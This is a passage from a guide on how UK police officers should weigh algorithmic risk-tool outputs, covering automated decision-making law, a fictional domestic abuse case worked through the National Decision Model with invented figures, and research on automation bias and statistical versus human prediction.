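A force can set these safeguards aside when necessary for reasons such as preventing crime, protecting public security or avoiding prejudice to an investigation. It must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as reasonably practicable. For example, if software placed a suspected fraudster under closer monitoring, telling him would defeat the purpose. The force could choose not to tell him, but an officer would soon have to reconsider the decision properly. The suspect might never know that this had happened, so the protection depends heavily on how seriously the officer takes the task.

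The stricter rules cover decisions based even partly on sensitive processing, which includes the processing of data on race or health and of biometric data used to identify someone. A force may take these decisions by automated means only with the person's explicit consent or where the law requires or authorises it. The police will seldom have a suspect's explicit consent, and it is uncertain how much automated decision-making "authorised by law" allows.

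The change does not permit automatic arrests, because PACE still requires a constable to personally suspect the person. It matters more for decisions that no statute assigns to a particular officer, such as closing a crime report or prioritising cases. Even for these, the College of Policing calls for a human to decide, which is now stricter than what the Act requires.

### What counts as meaningful involvement

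The Act does not define meaningful human involvement. It specifies only that anyone assessing such involvement must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means automated processing that evaluates or predicts something about a person. A domestic abuse score is a clear example of profiling. The Secretary of State can, with Parliament's approval, make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement.

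The fullest official account comes from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. In its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), the ICO expects a person with the authority to change the decision to review it while the review can still affect the outcome, which must be before the decision takes effect. The reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limits and risks, and should take account of the relevant data behind the result. All this applies to every decision, so a supervisor who checks one case in twenty does not provide human involvement in the other nineteen. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement either. The organisation should keep a record of the reviewer's involvement.

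In one of the ICO's examples, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before deciding to issue a warning. The ICO regards this as meaningful involvement. A sergeant who reads the records behind a "high" rating before deciding what to do would be in a similar position, but one who sees only the rating would not.

The ICO wrote this draft for the UK GDPR, the general data protection regime, not for Part 3. Both regimes now use the same test, so the draft is a good indication of what the ICO would expect of a force, but it does not settle how Part 3 applies. The ICO's older page for law enforcement, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, still described the replaced rules in July 2026 and was marked as under review. It says the reviewer must consider "all the available input and output data" and rules out a token review. Few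 response officers could examine all the input data during a shift, so the draft's wording about relevant data is more realistic.

In *The Data Use and Access Act 2025 (DUAA)*, updated on 19 June 2026, the ICO confirmed that all the Act's data protection provisions were in force and that it had consulted on the draft. Its *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations apply meaningful human involvement inconsistently. This casts some doubt on the claim in its older law enforcement page that solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes are rare in law enforcement. The claim holds if every decision with an officer's name on it counts as human, but if some officers approve whatever appears on the screen, such decisions may be more common than the ICO thought.

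### Equality, human rights and disclosure

*PACE Code C 2019 (accessible)* states that the Equality Act 2010 requires the police to have due regard to the need to eliminate unlawful discrimination. In the Bridges case of 2020, the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached this duty over its facial recognition software. The duty falls mainly on the force, which chooses and tests the tool. But *PACE Code I 2023 (accessible)* states that officers themselves must not discriminate on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability when they use their powers. Departing from the tool's ratings can breach this rule as easily as a biased score can, for instance if an officer lowers "high" ratings mostly for white suspects.

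Human rights law requires a lawful basis for taking away someone's liberty. In *O'Hara v. the United Kingdom* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation in the arrest of Mr O'Hara, where four reliable informants had independently implicated him. An officer should be careful about comparing a score with that kind of evidence. A tool may draw on four police records that all repeat one neighbour's allegation, in which case the officer would have only one source. The right to private life also requires the police to keep any intrusion proportionate, and a high score does not make every intrusion proportionate.

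If a case goes to court, the algorithm's output may matter to the defence. Investigators must retain relevant material and reveal it to the prosecutor. Under the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, the prosecutor must disclose unused material that might reasonably be considered capable of weakening the prosecution case or helping the accused. If a facial search returns five candidates and the accused is third, the other four names could support an argument that the police have the wrong person, so the officer should keep the whole list. It is less clear how much the defence could obtain about the software itself, such as its error rates or test results, particularly if a supplier holds them.

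### Evidence that an officer judged independently

Green lists as an open question how human decision makers can prove they used independent judgement. The rules above suggest what a court or regulator would look for, although no court has set out a list. When an officer records her reasoning matters because O'Hara concerns what she knew when she acted. Essex Police arrested Barrymore in June 2007, and the officers signed their witness statements in June 2015. A note made at the time is much better evidence than an eight-year-old memory, especially when the officer must separate what she thought from what a screen displayed.

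The most useful evidence would be specific to the case. Suppose two officers each arrest a man with a "high" rating for domestic abuse. One notes only the rating. The other notes that the victim described a threat made that evening, that a neighbour heard it, and that the rating was consistent with both. The second officer could defend the arrest even if the tool later proved worthless. Requiring every decision to be defensible without the tool would be too strict, because an officer may properly give weight to sound advice when, say, choosing between two visits. Even then, she should be able to explain why she trusted the advice in that case.

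System logs can support or undermine the officer's account by showing whether she opened the underlying records before confirming the result, and how long she spent on them. A log of forty ratings confirmed in two minutes would be hard to reconcile with a claim that she had considered each one. Records of her training, and of whether she had the authority to choose differently, would help to show whether she was able to exercise judgement.

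A force's overall figures are weaker evidence. If officers agree with a tool in 98 per cent of cases, they may be approving its results automatically, or the tool may be good and the cases easy. Frequent disagreement does not prove careful thought either, since an officer could reject scores out of habit or prejudice. The figures become more informative when a supervisor compares them with the files to see whether officers noticed when the tool missed something obvious.

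## How does an algorithm's output pass through each stage of the model?

This section applies the National Decision Model's official questions to an algorithmic output, stage by stage. It is not an official procedure, because the College of Policing wrote those questions for police decisions in general. The College's *First response national decision model (NDM) tool* is a precedent for adapting them to one type of work. It applies the model to domestic abuse calls and, at the information stage, tells officers to get a full picture of the incident from the call handler.

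A domestic abuse call is also a good example because the officer has to judge future harm on limited information. Suppose a neighbour rings 999 at 9.40 on a Friday night after hearing shouting and a crash in the next flat. Control room staff send PC Malik. They tell her that a woman called Dana lives there with her partner, Lee, that officers have attended twice before, and that police arrested Lee two years ago for assaulting Dana but never charged him. They also tell her that the force's risk tool, which searches police records on each couple, has flagged the case as a risk of serious harm. The example is fictional, including the tool and its figures.

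### Information: where the flag came from

The NDM's first questions are about what the officer knows and does not know. PC Malik knows that a tool has flagged the case, but she does not know whether Lee is going to hurt Dana. The flag is a claim with a source, and she can question it as she would any other claim.

Police guidance already tells staff how to do this for other kinds of information. The College of Policing's *Evaluation* asks them to establish the provenance, accuracy and reliability of any information, whichever part of the force holds it. For intelligence, the College of Policing's *Intelligence cycle* (2026) adds a check on how long somebody has known the information. In Dana's case, PC Malik would want three answers about the flag:

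- **What data did the tool use?** It used calls to the police, arrests and the risk grades that officers gave after earlier visits.
- **How old are the data?** The tool last read the records on Monday, four days before the call.
- **What could it not see?** It had nothing from the past four days, and nothing that Dana, Lee or their neighbours had never reported.

The last answer matters a good deal in domestic abuse. The College of Policing's *Evolve*, part of its guidance on data-driven technologies, warns that police data may not reflect the true nature of crime because so much goes unreported. The College's *First response* (2015, updated March 2026) tells officers to consider that there may be a history of abuse even if nobody has called before. Some victims have more reason than others to stay silent, and the College's *Risks and vulnerabilities* (2015, updated March 2026) lists language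 barriers and insecure immigration status among the things that abusers exploit. The NDM tells officers to consider the aim of preventing discrimination when they assess a situation, and asking who is missing from the data is a practical way to do this.

Police also have a standard method for grading intelligence, called 3×5×2, with three grades for the source, five for the information and two codes for how staff may share it. The College of Policing's *Completing an intelligence report* allows for non-human sources such as CCTV, so it is reasonable to ask how a risk tool would be graded. The College does not apply the grades to risk tools, so the right-hand column of this table is an inference.

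| Source grade | Official meaning | A risk tool in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| 1, reliable | The source is competent and its past information has generally been reliable | The force has tested the tool on local cases, with good results, and officers know its error rates |
| 2, untested | The source is new to the person receiving the information, or nobody has substantiated what it provided | The tool is new, or the officer has no idea how often it is wrong |
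| 3, not reliable | There are reasonable grounds for doubt, which can include doubts about technical equipment | The tool has failed a recent test |

An officer who knows nothing about a tool's record should treat the tool much like an untested informant. Under the College of Policing's guidance, that means being cautious and trying to corroborate the information before acting on it, without assuming it is wrong.

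The grades for the information itself run from A, for information the source knows first-hand, to E, for information staff suspect is false. Staff could hardly grade a flag A, because it is not first-hand knowledge. It is closer to C, for information the source has heard from someone else. To reach B, second-hand information needs support from separate grade A intelligence, and staff must make sure that both do not come from the same original source.

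The comparison is limited because the grades suit reports of something that someone saw or heard, whereas a flag is a forecast. Oswald and Grace also point out that software that analyses intelligence, which is already uncertain, generates further intelligence. An officer who sees only the flag cannot tell whether it came from an anonymous tip or a colleague's observations.

There is also a risk that nobody will question the flag. According to the College of Policing, information from officers and staff does not generally need grading, and colleagues usually treat it as reliable. PC Malik hears about the flag from a control room colleague over the police radio, so she may trust it in the same way. But her colleague has only read out what was on the screen and may know no more about it than she does.

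### Assessment: what the flag predicts

At the assessment stage of the NDM, officers judge how likely harm is and how serious it would be. PC Malik cannot use the flag to judge either until she knows what event it predicts and over what period. In this example, the flag covers the next 12 months and predicts a killing, an attempted killing or an injury that needs hospital treatment.

A different tool might predict whether the police will get any further call. It could flag a couple who argue loudly every weekend and miss a controlling man whose partner is too frightened to use the phone. It would estimate the probability of another call but give almost no information about severity. The tool in Dana's case sets a minimum level of severity because it counts only serious harm, but it cannot distinguish a broken arm from a murder.

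A flag does not count as a risk assessment either. The College of Policing distinguishes three approaches to assessing risk. In unstructured judgement, which the College considers the least accurate, the assessor simply gives an opinion. An actuarial method uses only a mathematical model of risk factors, and is more accurate but "blind to specific contexts". In structured professional judgement, a tool can guide the assessor, who remains responsible for the grade. The flag is actuarial, while DARA, the 18-question form used by first responders, follows the structured approach. According to College press material, DARA "cannot be scored", so the officer has to consider the answers and choose standard, medium or high.

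Officers should also treat every domestic abuse case as high-risk until they have assessed it. If the tool had not flagged Dana's case, PC Malik would still have had to start from "high" and find reasons for a lower grade.

Suppose the force has tested the tool on 1,000 earlier domestic abuse cases and followed each for a year. The results below are invented.

| | Ended in serious harm | Did not | Total | Chance of serious harm |
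|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 | 30% (40 of 135) |
| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 | 1.2% (10 of 865) |
| All cases | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 5% (50 of 1,000) |

The tool gave the right answer in 895 of 1,000 cases, so a supplier could fairly advertise it as about 90 per cent accurate. Yet 95 of the 135 flagged cases, or 70 per cent, did not end in serious harm. This is because the base rate was low, with 19 harmless cases for every harmful one.

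The flag is still useful, because a flagged case is about six times as likely as the average case to end in serious harm. But 10 of the 50 harmful cases had no flag, so an officer who treated every unflagged case as safe would miss them.

The College of Policing's *Professional guidance to analysis* (2025) gives intelligence analysts a standard scale for describing probability, on which a 30 per cent chance is "unlikely". A risk tool might well label the same case "high", because "high" compares Dana's case with other cases, while "unlikely" describes the chance itself. An officer who saw only one of these labels could badly misjudge the danger. Few people would ignore a 30 per cent chance of a killing or a serious injury just because it would probably not happen.

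The figure also covers a whole year. If the risk were the same every day, 30 per cent over a year would be less than one in a thousand on any one night. But the risk varies, and the College of Policing warns that it can increase during and after the breakdown of a relationship. The flag does not show whether the risk is higher than usual tonight, so PC Malik has to find that out at the flat.

### Adding a fact that the tool did not have

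At the flat, Dana has a red mark on her wrist. She speaks to PC Malik alone in the kitchen and says that Lee grabbed her and smashed her phone, and that on Wednesday she told him she was leaving. The College of Policing lists a current or imminent separation among the factors that make a victim more vulnerable. The tool could not have taken this separation into account because its data stopped on Monday.

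To see how much a recent separation should change the assessment, suppose it is present in 60 per cent of cases that end in serious harm and 20 per cent of the others, which makes it three times as common in the harmful cases. These figures are also invented.

Of the 40 flagged cases that ended in serious harm, 24 would involve a separation, as would 19 of the 95 flagged cases that did not end in serious harm. PC Malik now knows that Dana's case belongs with these 43, of which 24 (56 per cent) ended in serious harm.

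There is a quicker way to reach the same answer. Among flagged cases the odds of serious harm are 40 to 95. The new fact is three times as common in harmful cases, so she can multiply the first number by three, giving odds of 120 to 95. The chance is then 120 out of 215, or 56 per cent. The general rule is:

odds after the new fact = odds before it × (how common the fact is in harmful cases ÷ how common it is in the others)

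The rule also works for unflagged cases. Their odds start at 10 to 855 and become 30 to 855, so the chance rises from 1.2 per cent to 3.4 per cent. The same fact, with the same strength, therefore raises the chance above 50 per cent in a flagged case but leaves it below the 5 per cent average in an unflagged one. On the analysts' scale, the flagged case moves from "unlikely" to "likely or probably", while the unflagged case remains a "remote chance".

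| | Before the new fact | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged case | 30% (40 of 135) | 56% (120 of 215) |
| Unflagged case | 1.2% (10 of 865) | 3.4% (30 of 885) |

A separation still matters when there is no flag, because the chance has almost tripled to 3.4 per cent, or about one case in 29. That may justify several minor precautions, though perhaps not the most drastic ones. A tool that works from old records will also be weakest when a violent relationship has never come to police attention.

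If PC Malik established that there had been no separation, the chance in a flagged case would fall to 17 per cent (16 of 92), but she would need to be sure. The College of Policing lists fear, distrust of the police and long-term trauma among the reasons why victims may not give a full account. Research in Practice's *Policing, child protection and domestic violence and abuse (DVA)*, a research summary, adds that victims' answers can vary with the gender, ethnicity and position of the officer who asks. If Dana had said nothing about leaving, PC Malik would not have known whether there had been a separation, and she should not have lowered the risk because of Dana's silence.

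All these results assume that, among cases that end in serious harm, separation is equally common whether or not the tool flagged the case, and that the same is true among cases that do not. This could easily be wrong, because couples who are separating may call the police more often, and the tool counts calls. Suppose that 40 per cent of the flagged cases without serious harm involved a separation, instead of 20 per cent. PC Malik would then be comparing 24 cases that ended in serious harm with 38 that did not, and the chance of serious harm would be 39 per cent, not 56.

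Officers will not do these sums at the scene, and few forces could supply the figures. But the arithmetic shows that how much a new fact should change the assessment depends on the starting point. It also shows that an officer can learn something important without proving the tool wrong. The tool may have given a sound estimate from the records it had on Monday, and PC Malik has a better one because she has spoken to Dana.

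### Counting the same fact twice

PC Malik also knows that officers arrested Lee two years ago for assaulting Dana. The tool used the same arrest record, so the flag already reflects it, and raising the risk further because of the arrest would count it twice.

In an extreme case, the tool might flag only people with an earlier arrest for violence. All 135 flagged cases would then have such an arrest, so Lee's would not distinguish him from the others. His chance of serious harm would still be 40 in 135, or 30 per cent. An officer who knew that such arrests were three times as common in harmful cases, and multiplied the odds by three, would wrongly arrive at 56 per cent, because the flag already takes the arrest into account.

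Most tools combine many factors, so a fact in the data will usually have had only a partial effect on the output. The file may also contain details that the tool's data left out. If the tool recorded only an arrest, and the file shows that Lee had threatened Dana with a knife, the knife is new information even though the arrest is not. The officer can ask whether the tool's data could have included the fact. If so, the officer should not give it full weight again.

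Officers find it harder to notice repeated information when it comes through another person. Dana may describe the assault of two years ago, the neighbour may remember the police coming, and an old log may mention it too. All three accounts are of one event, which the tool has already counted. The intelligence grading rule that corroboration must not come from the same original source deals with the same problem.

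Earlier risk grades can cause it as well. The College of Policing tells officers to check previous risk assessments before they arrive. Suppose an officer graded Dana's case "high" last year and the tool used that grade. PC Malik might see both that grade and the tool's flag and think two sources had independently reached the same view, when the flag partly repeats her colleague's opinion. Her own grade tonight may feed into the next flag. A force could help by listing, beside each output, the main records that contributed to it.

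### Powers and policy: what the facts allow

A high estimate of risk does not give an officer any power. At this stage of the NDM, PC Malik has to identify which powers and legislation might apply, based on the facts of the incident. For an arrest, she has Dana's account, the mark on Dana's wrist and the broken phone, which would be just as relevant without the tool.

The flag can add little to the grounds for entering the flat. Under section 17 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a constable may enter premises to save life or limb. The College of Policing, citing a 2010 High Court case, explains that officers must fear that something has happened, or may happen, that could involve serious injury. Concern for someone's welfare is not enough. If nobody had opened the door, a forecast about the next 12 months would have been a poor reason for breaking it down. A cry for help would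 be much better evidence, because it concerns what is happening inside. The College also wants officers to record which power of entry they relied on and their grounds for believing it applied.

Under the NDM, the officer then considers local policy. The government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* states that forces are expected to make clear who is accountable for how police personnel use an AI system's output. Suppose PC Malik's force requires officers to speak to a sergeant before grading a flagged case as "standard". This rule does not determine the grade or give her a power of arrest or entry.

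She can also act outside a policy if she has good reason. Under South Yorkshire Police's *Intelligence Management*, for example, the force follows the national guidance on intelligence unless there are exceptional circumstances, and anyone who departs from it must justify the decision in line with the NDM. A rule about a risk tool could use the same wording.

The model's official questions at this stage include "Is there any research evidence?" For an algorithmic output, the obvious evidence is the force's own test of the tool. PC Malik does not need to read the test report during a shift, but somebody should have told her that most flagged cases do not end in serious harm and that one in five harmful cases is never flagged.

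### Options: finding out more, or departing from the flag

Under the NDM, officers should consider the limits of their information and the time available when they compare options. One option is to find out more before deciding. PC Malik could check whether Lee is on bail or subject to a court order, look at the records behind the flag, or ask a domestic abuse specialist for advice. She should do so if the answer might change her decision and Dana will be safe in the meantime. If she would arrest Lee whatever the records contained, she can look at them later.

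The College of Policing's *Checklists, guides and support* asks forces to match a set of possible interventions to each grade of risk. Its framework for choosing among them, PLANBI, covers proportionality, legality, accountability, necessity and the best information available at the time. The College's list of measures for reducing risk includes arresting the suspect, seeking a restraining order, enforcing bail conditions and arranging a fast police response. The College also warns that moving a victim out of her home may be unavoidable but can traumatise her further. An officer might therefore arrange a fast response even when the probability of harm is fairly low, but want stronger grounds before urging a victim to leave her home.

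PC Malik decides to arrest Lee for assault and criminal damage, and grades the risk as high. The tool does not make the arrest decision for the officer. Nor should the victim be asked to make it: an older version of the College of Policing's *First response quick reference guide* tells officers never to ask the victim whether she wants an arrest, because "That is your decision."

PC Malik's decision agrees with the flag, but her options should also have included departing from it. Suppose Lee had emigrated in the spring, nobody had told the police, and the noise came from Dana and her sister dropping a wardrobe. The flag would then predict harm from a man living thousands of miles away. PC Malik could grade the risk lower once she had confirmed the story, preferably with someone other than the two people in the flat, since frightened victims sometimes give false explanations.

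An officer can also depart from the tool's output by grading a case higher. Dana's account could still have justified a "high" grade if the tool had not flagged the case. The College of Policing asks for a clear rationale when staff consider downgrading a case, and warns that a case graded too low may not receive the intervention it needs. That warning concerns risk grades, not algorithmic outputs, but wrongly dismissing a flag would have the same consequence for the victim. Wrongly raising a grade may waste resources or intrude on a family, so that decision needs reasons too.

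Under the NDM, the officer also considers what to do if things do not go as expected. Lee will be in custody tonight, which lowers the immediate risk, but he could be out by morning. The College advises officers not to delay safeguarding because of a temporary reduction in risk. PC Malik therefore helps Dana plan where to stay and asks the custody sergeant to make sure someone warns her before Lee's release.

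### Action and review: what to record

The record should match the seriousness of the incident, so a possible threat to someone's life calls for a fairly full note. Under the College of Policing's governance guidance on domestic abuse, managers should require officers to record what they did to make the victim safer, and why they made no arrest if they had grounds for one.

For a decision that involved an algorithmic output, the note should keep three things apart: what the tool indicated, what the officer found and decided for herself, and what happened afterwards. PC Malik's note might read:

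> 22:35. Before I arrived, control told me the risk tool had flagged this case for serious harm in the next 12 months, using records up to Monday. Dana told me that Lee grabbed her wrist and broke her phone tonight. I saw a red mark and the phone. She told him on Wednesday that she is leaving, which was not in the tool's data. Lee's arrest two years ago was, so I have not treated it as a separate reason. I arrested Lee on Dana's account and what I saw. I assessed the risk as high because of tonight's violence and the separation, with the flag as support. Dana will stay with a friend. Custody will warn her before Lee's release.

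The note takes a minute or two to write and would let another officer follow the reasoning. Writing "High risk as per system" would be quicker but would leave out the officer's own reasons. Police Professional's *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool* reports that a free-text section in the pilot of a new risk form encouraged officers to give clear reasons for their grade. A similar box beside an algorithmic output might have the same effect, though a busy officer could still paste in a stock phrase.

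The distinction between the flag and PC Malik's own assessment matters again when she hands over the case. The College of Policing wants a handover to include any risk assessment and grade, the history of abuse and anything relevant to bail. A specialist who carries out a second assessment will consider her grade, and may count the flag twice if they also see it and do not know that she took it into account.

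Someone then has to update the assessment. The NPCC's *Police use of domestic abuse risk assessment tools* describes a risk assessment as "a snapshot in time". If Lee breaches his bail on Sunday, the case has changed, and the flag may not reflect that. The record should also show what happened later, including whether Lee came back and what protection Dana received, because otherwise nobody can learn from the decision.

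### How a supervisor reviews the decision

Officers should expect their supervisors to review their decisions routinely. The College of Policing's *Phase 1* (2013), its guidance on preparing for critical incidents, presents this quality assurance as support for staff and warns against using it to create a blame culture. The College also advises managers to dip-sample domestic abuse incidents, which means checking a selection of them.

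PC Malik's sergeant could work through the NDM's review questions in the following way:

| Stage | What the sergeant checks in Dana's case |
|---|---|
| Information | What had PC Malik learned by the time she made the arrest, and did she know how old the tool's data were? |
| Assessment | Did she understand what the flag predicted, and did she count any fact twice? |
| Powers and policy | Would the arrest have been lawful without the flag, and did she follow the local rule on the tool? |
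| Options | Did she consider finding out more, and could she have departed from the flag? |
| Action and review | Do her reasons support the grade, and did anyone reassess the risk when Lee's situation changed? |

The sergeant should judge the decision on what PC Malik knew that night, not on the outcome. In the invented figures, 19 of the 43 flagged cases with a recent separation did not end in serious harm, so the "high" grade was not necessarily a mistake if Lee never troubles Dana again. Even if he attacks her in March, that does not prove that PC Malik should have done more.

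Agreement with the tool should not exempt a poor decision from review. If sergeants examine only the cases in which officers departed from a flag, officers will learn that agreeing is the safe choice. When a case is flagged, the sergeant should question an unexplained "high" as readily as an unexplained "standard". Under the College of Policing's older *First response supervisor's checklist* (2015), supervisors look at whether officers completed the DARA questions as a real aid to investigation or as a "tick box exercise", and the same check would suit a risk tool.

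Dip-sampling can miss false negatives. In the invented figures, only 10 of the 865 unflagged cases ended in serious harm, so a sergeant who picked 50 of the 865 at random would expect to find less than one of the ten, and might conclude that the tool missed nothing. To learn from false negatives, the force has to start with the cases that ended in serious harm and work back to see what information the tool and the officer had. It can then ask whether officers noticed a danger that the tool had missed, and whether they felt able to act on it.

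### When there are only seconds

Suppose instead that PC Malik hears a scream as she reaches the door. She cannot ask about the tool's data, compare grades of intelligence or estimate how a separation changes the odds. The College of Policing does not expect her to take each stage separately then.

Some of the model applies even then. She has to consider what is happening in front of her, whether anyone is in immediate danger, whether she has a power to act and which reasonable action would protect people. She can answer most of these questions from the scream. She would go in whether or not the tool had flagged the case, and the lack of a flag would be no reason to wait outside.

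The flag is more useful a few minutes before PC Malik arrives. The College of Policing expects officers to gather relevant information before they arrive, and with the flag, the control room might send a second officer or PC Malik might ask about weapons on the way. Other steps, such as training, have to happen long before the call. If the force has taught her what the tool predicts, what information it lacks and how often it is wrong, she does not need to work this out in the car.

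Once everyone is safe, she can return to the steps she skipped: speaking to Dana, checking the records and reconsidering the risk before anyone decides whether to release Lee. Her note should separate what she knew when she went through the door from what she learned afterwards, such as details of the flag that she read only at midnight.

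## How much weight should an officer give the output, and what if they disagree with it?

PC Malik's own assessment agreed with the flag, so she did not have to choose between them. When an officer and a tool disagree, somebody has to decide how much weight to give each. Psychologists have studied a similar choice, between an expert and a formula, since the 1950s. Their results mostly favour the formula, though the officer still has more to do than that suggests.

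### Statistical prediction and unaided judgement

The American psychologist Paul Meehl brought the question to prominence in a 1954 book. Grove and Lloyd, in *Meehl's contribution to clinical versus statistical prediction*, credit him with a crucial distinction between gathering information about a person and combining it. PC Malik gathers information when she talks to Dana in the kitchen, which no formula could have done for her. Meehl asked whether a person or a formula makes better use of the facts once somebody has them.

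In *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, Grove and Meehl describe two ways of combining facts to make a prediction. In the clinical method, people think a case over informally and perhaps discuss it with colleagues. In the mechanical method, they apply a fixed procedure, such as an equation, so the same facts always give the same answer. Across 136 studies of many kinds of prediction, the mechanical method was "almost invariably equal to or superior to" the clinical one.

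In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that mechanical methods were only about 10 per cent more accurate on average than human judgement. If that is a relative gain, a formula would get about 66 predictions in 100 right where a person got 60. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method was substantially better in between 33 and 47 per cent of the studies, so in most of them it had no substantial advantage.

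Formulas probably do well partly because they are consistent. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews mostly American research on judges who use risk tools. In one study it covers, judges released defendants with a 75 per cent predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48 per cent risk, and paid too much attention to the current charge. The researchers also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions. In a simulation, the model reduced crime more than the judges had, presumably because it applied their usual habits consistently.

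None of this proves that a particular police tool is better than a particular officer. In *Data Analytics and Algorithmic Bias in Policing*, a briefing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence and security think tank, Babuta and Oswald accept that statistical forecasting outperforms unstructured judgement under controlled conditions. However, they found the evidence on individual risk tools less clear, largely because little research existed on the algorithms in use. Babuta's later doctoral thesis, *Behavioural Analytics in Policing*, adds that the few published evaluations concentrate on statistical accuracy and often ignore whether a tool helps practitioners. When researchers compared a widely used American pretrial tool with judges, the tool made more errors and wrongly predicted reoffending more often.

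### From a group to one person

Babuta and Oswald think a risk score is better understood as a classification of a group than as a prediction about one person. The flag grouped Dana and Lee's case with 135 past cases, 40 of which ended in serious harm. It did not show whether their case would also end in serious harm.

The 30 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from only 135 cases. A standard calculation gives a range of roughly 22 to 38 per cent for the true rate. The group includes people with very different risks, such as couples who have recently separated and couples who have not, so a tool can be right on average about the group and badly wrong about some of the people in it. A tool's accuracy also tends to fall when a force uses it on people who were not in the original data.

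A figure for a group is an uncertain guide to any one member, so some experts distrust statistical predictions about individuals. This is a poor reason to prefer an officer's impression, which is also uncertain, usually to a degree nobody has measured. The officer should instead look for facts that show where in the group the person belongs, and be more hesitant to take drastic steps on the figure alone.

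Structured professional judgement, the approach behind the DARA form, is a compromise between using a formula and relying on unaided expert judgement. The officer works through a fixed list of factors that research has linked to the harm, looks for evidence of each one, and considers how it applies to this person before choosing a grade. The list makes her less likely to forget to ask about threats, and a supervisor can see what she considered. In Meehl's terms, it standardises how facts are gathered but leaves the officer to combine them, a task that formulas tend to do better than people.

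An officer can add an algorithmic output to the list of factors, but should not give every factor the same weight. A flag that local tests have strongly linked to serious harm deserves much more weight than one extra question on the form, while a flag from a tool that nobody has tested locally deserves much less. The most defensible approach is to start from the tested rate and adjust it for facts the tool lacked, such as Dana's separation.

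### Decisive facts, real and imagined

The standard example of such a fact comes from Meehl. A formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. In Dana's case, the equivalent would have been proof that Lee had emigrated.

Most facts that officers notice at the scene are much weaker evidence than a broken leg. Suppose Lee is calm and polite to the police. If 60 per cent of men in harmful cases behave like that, and 70 per cent of men in other cases do, his politeness lowers the chance of serious harm in a flagged case only from 30 to 27 per cent. An officer who found him reasonable might lower the grade by a whole band, which would be far too much.

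The usual reply to Meehl's broken-leg example is that people find exceptions too often. Departing from the tool's output improves results only if officers are right more often than the tool in the cases where they disagree. If officers lowered the grade in 50 of the 135 flagged cases without any real insight, about 15 of those 50 would end in serious harm.

Another study of bail decisions in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review supports both sides of this argument. It covered 62 judges who could overrule a tool, some of whom made better decisions than the tool's recommendations would have produced. These judges found useful information beyond the tool, and were less likely to release defendants when there were aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. Judges who did worse than the tool also looked beyond it, but they were more likely to jail people with an address in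 another state, which was not a particularly good sign of future misconduct. The sample is small, and it would be hard to know in advance which group a new judge or sergeant would join.

The police officers Babuta and Oswald interviewed were also divided. One expected and welcomed disagreement with the algorithm, because if officers didn't challenge it, they would have put their professional judgement aside. Another thought that "professional judgement might just be another word for bias".

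### What people do when they can overrule an algorithm

People can misuse advice by accepting or rejecting it too readily. Automation bias, the tendency to accept it too readily, includes following wrong advice (errors of commission) and failing to act because the system gave no alert (errors of omission). Researchers call the tendency to reject it too readily algorithm aversion.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured both tendencies in 236 cadets at the US Army academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education who had done the same experiment in 2022. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from a supposed AI system or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers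 made the advice right or wrong at random, and described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

In the easier rounds, the public followed incorrect advice from the AI in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often for a "tested" adviser as for an untested one (8.5 against 4.6 per cent), while the label made almost no difference to the public.

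Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the cadets' better results, though they admit they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of practice answers right against 52 per cent for the public, and people who know the answer need advice less. The researchers also chose right and wrong advice at random, so the "tested" label did not indicate whether the advice was right. The cadets' response to the label was sensible only if they could assume it was true, and the same applies to an officer who is told that a tool is "validated".

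In the first randomised field trial of a risk tool in court, which covered 1,891 cases, judges followed the tool's recommendations about 70 per cent of the time. But their false positive and false negative rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who did not see the recommendations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that there is little sign that judges rely too much on these tools, and in one of the studies they review, the tool's influence declined over time. Their conclusion may not apply to the police, because a judge can hear argument from both sides, while a response officer often has to decide alone within minutes.

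The evidence from police officers is more worrying. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites research on live facial recognition in London, where officers judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were, even though their job was to check the matches and they were free to reject them.

Another weakness is selective acceptance, which means following advice mainly when it fits what a person already believes. In an experiment reported in *"Just like I thought"*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) showed Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed the recommendations that matched their intuitive professional judgement, and explanations made no difference to their trust.

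Selective acceptance is hard to detect because each decision can look reasonable. An officer who already thinks Lee is dangerous may cite the flag as support, while one who thinks Dana is exaggerating may note that most flagged cases do not lead to harm. Both statements are true, but neither officer has let the flag change their mind. If this happens often, the tool will make officers more confident but no more accurate.

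Departing from the output can also add to discrimination. In several American studies that Green cites, judges treated black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. A force that checked only its tool for bias would miss bias in how officers depart from its output.

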